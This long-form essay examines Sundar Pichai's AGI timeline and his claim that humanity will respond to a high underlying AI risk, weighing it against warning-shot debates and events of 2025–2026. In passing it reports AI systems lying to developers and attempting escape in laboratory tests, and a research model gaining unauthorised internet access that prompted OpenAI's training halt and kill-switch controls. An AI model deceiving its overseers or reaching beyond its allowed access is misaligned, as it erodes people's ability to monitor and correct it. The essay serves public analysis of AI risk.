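On Decoder, Pichai said that he and Hassabis now shared a definition of AGI as a system that can comprehensively perform the wide range of cognitive tasks that people can, at a comparable level. The word "comprehensively" makes this stricter than Fridman's "a lot of the main fields", especially for jagged AI, because one serious weakness would disqualify a system. If Pichai has kept the same date under this stricter definition, his forecast has become more optimistic.

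He told Patel that AI could "not yet" make novel discoveries on its own. The mathematical results of 2026 have weakened that objection. He was more confident about the underlying technology, and saw no reason to expect AI's progress to level off. He compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to the basic design that nearly all computers have shared since the 1940s, while the software they run has changed greatly.

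Pichai also said that Google was preparing to publish its definition of AGI. It appears not to have done so yet. In his August message to staff about Hassabis's new role, Pichai wrote of shaping "the future of AGI" but gave neither a definition nor a date. In the note that Pichai and Hassabis published with that message, Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand".

### Hassabis and Brockman

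Hassabis has brought his date forward faster than Pichai has. He ended Google's presentation at I/O in May 2026 by saying humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that he and his colleagues had "debated" the line beforehand. He still expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. He admitted he had chosen provocative words to make governments and economists take the subject more seriously.

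In October Hassabis told Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away, which means between late 2028 and late 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, as quoted by Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Five months earlier he had called 2029 possible, and now it was the latest year he expected. Kanchwala points out that he had given several longer ranges earlier in the year, so it is uncertain exactly how his forecast changed, but it clearly moved nearer.

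On 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, presented the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, to reporters and ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A month earlier OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, had suggested much the same in a published conversation, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026).

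Brockman's standard is loose. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* notes that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. When Ben Thompson pressed him in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that what mattered was whether a system could learn from its users and adapt to their needs. Thompson wondered whether AGI required a model that learns continuously, an ability Karpathy had found missing. Brockman considered the mechanism a detail and said that models that simply write notes to themselves and read them later had gone "unreasonably far". Astra can also operate ordinary software through the screen, another ability Karpathy had found missing. If a year has been enough to fix much of what Karpathy expected to take ten, his forecast was probably too long. But he was asking for reliability, which neither demonstrations nor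 benchmarks measure well.

In March, no leading system could master the games in ARC-AGI-3. Astra later did so well on them that Brockman declared the test "saturated". The foundation that runs the test called the result meaningful progress towards generalization but said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, that he was confident people could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra failed. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition of AGI is stable enough to test. She asked which humans an AGI would have to be smarter than, and at what.

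Financial interests also affect these judgments. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh suspects it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Jensen Huang, who announced after Astra's release that "AGI has arrived", runs Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while also suggesting it was "sort of" here.

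### How the date fares under each definition

Whether Pichai's forecast proves right depends more on how AGI is defined than on what AI is likely to do in the next few years.

| What would count as AGI | Position in December 2026 | "Slightly after 2030" |
|---|---|---|
| A system that learns from its users and adapts to them (Brockman) | Reached, in Brockman's opinion | Too late |
| Expert level in a lot of the main fields (Fridman) | Reached in some fields and close in others | Probably too late |
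| Better than humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not reached | Open |
| All the cognitive abilities of the human mind (Hassabis, and in substance Pichai in 2026) | Not reached; Hassabis expects it in 2028 or 2029 | Open, and a little late if Hassabis is right |
| Any economically valuable task, at human level or better (Karpathy) | Not reached; in 2025 Karpathy expected it around 2035 | Too early if Karpathy is right |

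Pichai was answering Fridman's definition of AGI, and by that definition his forecast was probably too cautious. AI now does expert work in mathematics, programming and computer security. OpenAI rates Astra as potentially able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Someone could still object that medicine, teaching and law are main fields too, and that answering a doctor's questions is only part of being a doctor. But progress would have to slow sharply for AI to take more than four more years to meet such a loose definition.

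Pichai's date is still a reasonable guess under the stricter definition he has since adopted. Hassabis has proposed a test for one part of that definition. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be strong evidence of originality, but failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, and the system might fail because it had too little training data. A system that passed might also lack other human abilities. Jagged systems lack consistency, and Hassabis wants AGI to be more consistent than current models, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026).

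Pichai and Altman both say it hardly matters when AI becomes AGI, and for most users that is true, because a model is no more useful the day after someone calls it AGI. But Pichai also told Hard Fork that responsible laboratories would consult widely outside their own organizations as they approached the point where AI rapidly improves itself, and that companies must avoid racing one another "at those stages of AGI". To avoid racing then, companies would have to decide when those stages have begun.

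## The argument that humanity will respond to a high risk

The meaning of the long sentence that ends Pichai's answer about p(doom) is unclear. In the main text of the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, he is optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios, thinks "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", and has "a lot of faith" in humanity rising to meet the moment. But in a clip of the same answer at the start of the transcript, he says "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Read straight through, this is a denial that the risk is high.

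Two other transcripts, from Metacast and Speak AI, suggest that Pichai did say "but that doesn't mean". Software appears to have produced both, and both have the phrase in the main passage, so Fridman's typist probably left it out there. Metacast puts a comma after "mean". If that comma is right, Pichai began to say what his optimism did not mean, broke off, and started again with "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

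The comma is only a guess, but the rest of the answer supports it, and Pichai most likely meant that the risk is high. Nobody would infer a high risk from his optimism, so he had no reason to add a "but" to deny one. He then said, "But I have a lot of faith in humanity", which makes much more sense after admitting to a high risk than after dismissing one.

Pichai called the underlying risk "pretty high" but did not give a number. The 10 percent that some summaries attribute to him was Fridman's own estimate. "Pretty high" could mean 5 percent to an aircraft engineer and 50 percent to a gambler. The word "underlying" matters more, because it refers to the risk before people respond to the danger. Pichai was pessimistic about that risk but optimistic about how much of it would remain after they responded.

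### How the press reported it

The remark spread through Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column published eleven days after the interview. It quoted Pichai as optimistic, "but ... the underlying risk is actually pretty high". The ellipsis replaced "that doesn't mean I think", so readers could not tell that the remark was ambiguous. The column's reading is probably right, and it summarized his argument fairly. That September Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), about Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", repeated the shortened quotation without the argument.

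Headlines went further. Windows Central took the quotation from Axios, and Okemwa's *Google CEO claims the probability of AI causing existential doom* presented Pichai's remark about the underlying risk as a claim about the probability of doom, which he was optimistic about. The headline also called the catastrophe "imminent", a word he never used. The headline in the Argentine newspaper El Cronista said he had confessed that AI would destroy civilization, although the article correctly reported that he gave no figure.

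PPC Land (2025) made the opposite mistake by strengthening his argument. It credited him with a four-stage mechanism and supported it with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, COVID-19 vaccines and nuclear treaties. Pichai mentioned none of these. The closest he came to offering evidence was saying, near the end of the interview, that humanity had "relentlessly made the world better" and that he expected this to continue.

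### How the risk is supposed to fall

Pichai began with his experience of running a large organization, which he said can achieve "pretty much anything" if its leaders align people's incentives. He admitted that it is "very tough to organize all of humanity that way". But he argued that if p(doom) really is high, at some point everyone will want to lower it, and they will make more progress towards that. He called this a "self-modulating aspect" of the danger.

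According to this argument, fear aligns people's aims as a chief executive does in a company. When people see that the risk is high, they act together to reduce it, and the risk falls. However, a chief executive can also settle disputes and dismiss people who refuse to cooperate. People who all want to survive can still disagree about who should stop first, or whether anyone needs to stop at all.

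Some invented numbers show how much depends on timing. Suppose the underlying risk is 40 percent and a worldwide response would remove nine tenths of it. The remaining risk is then 4 percent. If the response comes too late half the time, the remaining risk is 4 percent in half the cases and 40 percent in the other half, or 22 percent overall. In general:

*R* = *U* × (1 − *p* × *e*)

Here *R* is the remaining risk, *U* is the underlying risk, *p* is the probability that the response comes in time, and *e* is the share of the risk it removes when it does. If a timely response removed all of the risk, the remaining risk would fall only from 22 percent to 20. With the original value of *e*, *p* would have to be 97 percent to bring the remaining risk down to 5 percent.

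The chance that humanity responds in time can fall to about half even if each step it requires is likely. Suppose people must see the danger early enough, rival companies and countries must agree about it, and those rivals must coordinate. If each step has an independent 80 percent chance of happening, all three happen only 51 percent of the time. Pichai can call the underlying risk high and be optimistic about the outcome without contradicting himself, but he has to be very confident in every step.

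### Sleepwalk bias

The philosopher Stefan Schubert had made a more careful version of the argument in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He argued that forecasters too often assume people will sleepwalk into disaster. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to prevent a revolution. Many people expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000, but programmers fixed them first. Schubert thought forecasters make this mistake partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts. Estimates of p(doom) can cause the same confusion, since few people who give one say whether it is a prediction or a warning.

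Schubert claimed only that this bias is one reason to worry less, and that stronger reasons might outweigh it. When a reader cited the First World War, the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis, Schubert added that people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster when it comes too fast, when they cannot clearly see it coming, or when more immediate concerns crowd it out. Conflicts, free-riding and a problem that is technically harder than people thought also make sleepwalking more likely.

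The year 2000 problem met almost none of these conditions. Everyone knew the date, programmers knew the remedy, and a bank could repair its own computers without waiting for its competitors. With advanced AI, nobody knows the date, there is no agreed remedy, and a company that stops to make its own systems safe may fall behind. Schubert himself listed AGI as a possible disaster that is hard to see coming.

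### Whether people would see it in time

Safety researchers have argued for years about warning shots, limited incidents that reveal a larger danger while there is still time to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, doubt that a clear one will come. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they point out that an AI "a tenth of the way to superintelligence" does not destroy a tenth of the planet. AIs have already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the public response was a "collective shrug". Each incident was easy to dismiss because it was rare or the test was artificial. A slightly worse incident the following year then attracts little attention.

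*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) sets out the conditions for an incident to produce a useful response. Among other things, people must blame AI for the incident and decide they want less AI development rather than more. An AI-designed virus would terrify people but might meet neither condition. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and proving that someone had used AI to design a virus would be harder still. Governments would also want AI's help in developing a vaccine. Cyberattacks present a similar problem. When Anthropic discovered in 2025 that attackers had used its Claude model, it argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to them also made it crucial for defence.

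*Preparing for a warning shot* is somewhat more hopeful. It argues that because AI has developed unevenly, the old assumption that catastrophe would come without warning now looks weaker. Jaggedness could be useful here, since an AI that is good at deception but bad at planning might get caught. But the essay also says that almost nobody is working out what to do when a warning shot happens.

Matthew Barnett has made the fullest case for Pichai's side. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), he criticized what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". AI had done little harm by then, yet President Biden had already issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, and leading scientists had signed a statement about extinction. Barnett expected AI to improve noticeably over years, giving regulators time to learn. He gave a 60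 to 90 percent probability that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models.

He may yet be right, but attention can also fade. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Barnett worried more about whether rules would be good than about whether they would come. His example was a 1998 American copyright law that banned people from breaking digital locks and, according to some critics, discouraged research on computer security.

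### Whether they would agree and act

Experts disagree widely about the size of the danger. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives views ranging from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99 percent to the belief of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI is much less likely than nuclear war to kill everyone. It adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. A government that wants AI development to continue can therefore find a distinguished scientist who agrees with it. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that several warnings have already failed because even experts could not agree on what was happening.

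Rivals might also keep developing AI even if they agree that it is dangerous. In 2025 JD Vance, the American vice president, said he did not know whether the government could step in to stop a dangerous AI, because China might not pause if the United States did. Each country might prefer that both stop, but the worst outcome for each is to stop alone, so each needs a way to check that the other has stopped. Shortly after his answer on p(doom), Pichai imagined the American and Chinese presidents talking over Beam, Google's lifelike video system, and making "progress a bit more". Better conversations would help, but they would not let either president inspect the other's data centres.

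People would also have to know what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause because they understood every part of the spacecraft, and later missions reached the Moon. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. A frightened and united humanity could stop building such systems, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, but it could not yet repair them as confidently as NASA repaired its spacecraft.

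Pichai's optimism could make a response less likely. Schubert warned that optimistic predictions can defeat themselves, and *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* develops the point. If an expert announces a risk of 40 percent, people may work hard enough to reduce it to 4. If the expert anticipates this and announces 4 percent, people may not bother, leaving the risk near 40. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone deciding that "now that people have been warned", things may turn out fine without their help.

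That attitude does more harm in an AI company's chief executive than in an ordinary listener, because the chief executive is one of the few people who could start the response. Pichai had an early opportunity in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. He would not commit to a pause, according to *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023).

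### Fridman's reply

Fridman called the answer "really, really well put" and agreed that people come together as a threat becomes more real. He added that people should also consider the probability of doom without AI. Humans can destroy themselves in other ways, and AI might make them wiser and reduce scarcity, a common cause of war. Pichai agreed and said it would be good to have AI's help with the toughest problems.

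The comparison is fair, but it does not automatically favor AI. If AI adds a 10 percent risk, as Fridman believes, it leaves humanity safer only if it reduces the other risks by more than 10 percentage points, so those risks must total more than 10 percent to begin with. An AI built more slowly could help with the same problems, so Fridman's point is a reason to build AI at some stage. It supports building it quickly only if the other dangers are too urgent to wait.

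### What people did in 2025 and 2026

By May 2026 Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, had told Axios that Mythos, an Anthropic model whose power had caught businesses and governments off guard, was "probably a good warning shot across the bow". He wanted safety work to speed up and said he was discussing measures with the leaders of other laboratories, but gave no details.

OpenAI has since provided the best evidence for Pichai's argument. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now trains these models without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.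 OpenAI saw a danger and acted before it became a disaster. But it was one company responding to an incident in its own systems, it did not need the agreement of a competitor or a foreign government, and it resumed after eleven days.

The public paid more attention to the risk that September than ever before. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for other senators.

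So far, much as Pichai predicted, people have become alarmed and a politician has proposed to act. But Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) described the companies as "full speed ahead" even as they practically begged for regulation or a global pause. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) gave the usual explanation, that slowing American companies could give China an advantage.

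Officials have mostly pursued harms that are easier to prove. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). The same month the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. These actions may make companies more careful, but they do not directly address the risk of losing control of a superintelligence.

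A lawsuit filed on 12 November comes closer to a response of this kind. Public Citizen and other nonprofits are suing Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits cite company leaders' own warnings about the threat to humanity, Claims Journal reported. If they win, such warnings will have helped to reduce the risk, as Pichai hoped, but through a ruling against his own company.

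These events support the early steps of Pichai's argument better than the later ones. Alarm has spread quickly and some people have acted on it, but competing companies and countries have not agreed to slow down. They may also have less time than he assumed, since Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away.

### Google's own record

Some of Google's leaders have been more outspoken about the danger than others. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), part of the campaign group's assessment of AI companies, cites Hassabis's comparison of AI with nuclear energy and the view of Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, that AI should be regulated. It quotes Pichai's line from Paris about the risk of missing out. Fortune (2026) noted that Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed the 2023 statement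 on extinction. Hassabis and Legg also signed it, but Pichai did not.

Google DeepMind has a plan for responding to danger, the Frontier Safety Framework, which it has published since 2024. The framework sets levels of dangerous ability at which the company should add safeguards. At an international summit in Seoul that year, Google also promised to be open about how it tests its most powerful models.

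In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking that promise. The letter was about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was leading the benchmarks when Pichai spoke to Fridman. Google had released the model in March but took about three weeks to publish a short account of its safety and more than a month to publish a fuller one. Google told Time magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It had said earlier that the March release was experimental and that it would publish its report when the model became generally available.

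Calling the release experimental is a weak defence, because the public was already using the model. The delay probably did no harm. But Pichai's argument depends on people learning that a risk is high while they can still act, and they rely largely on the company that built a new model to tell them.
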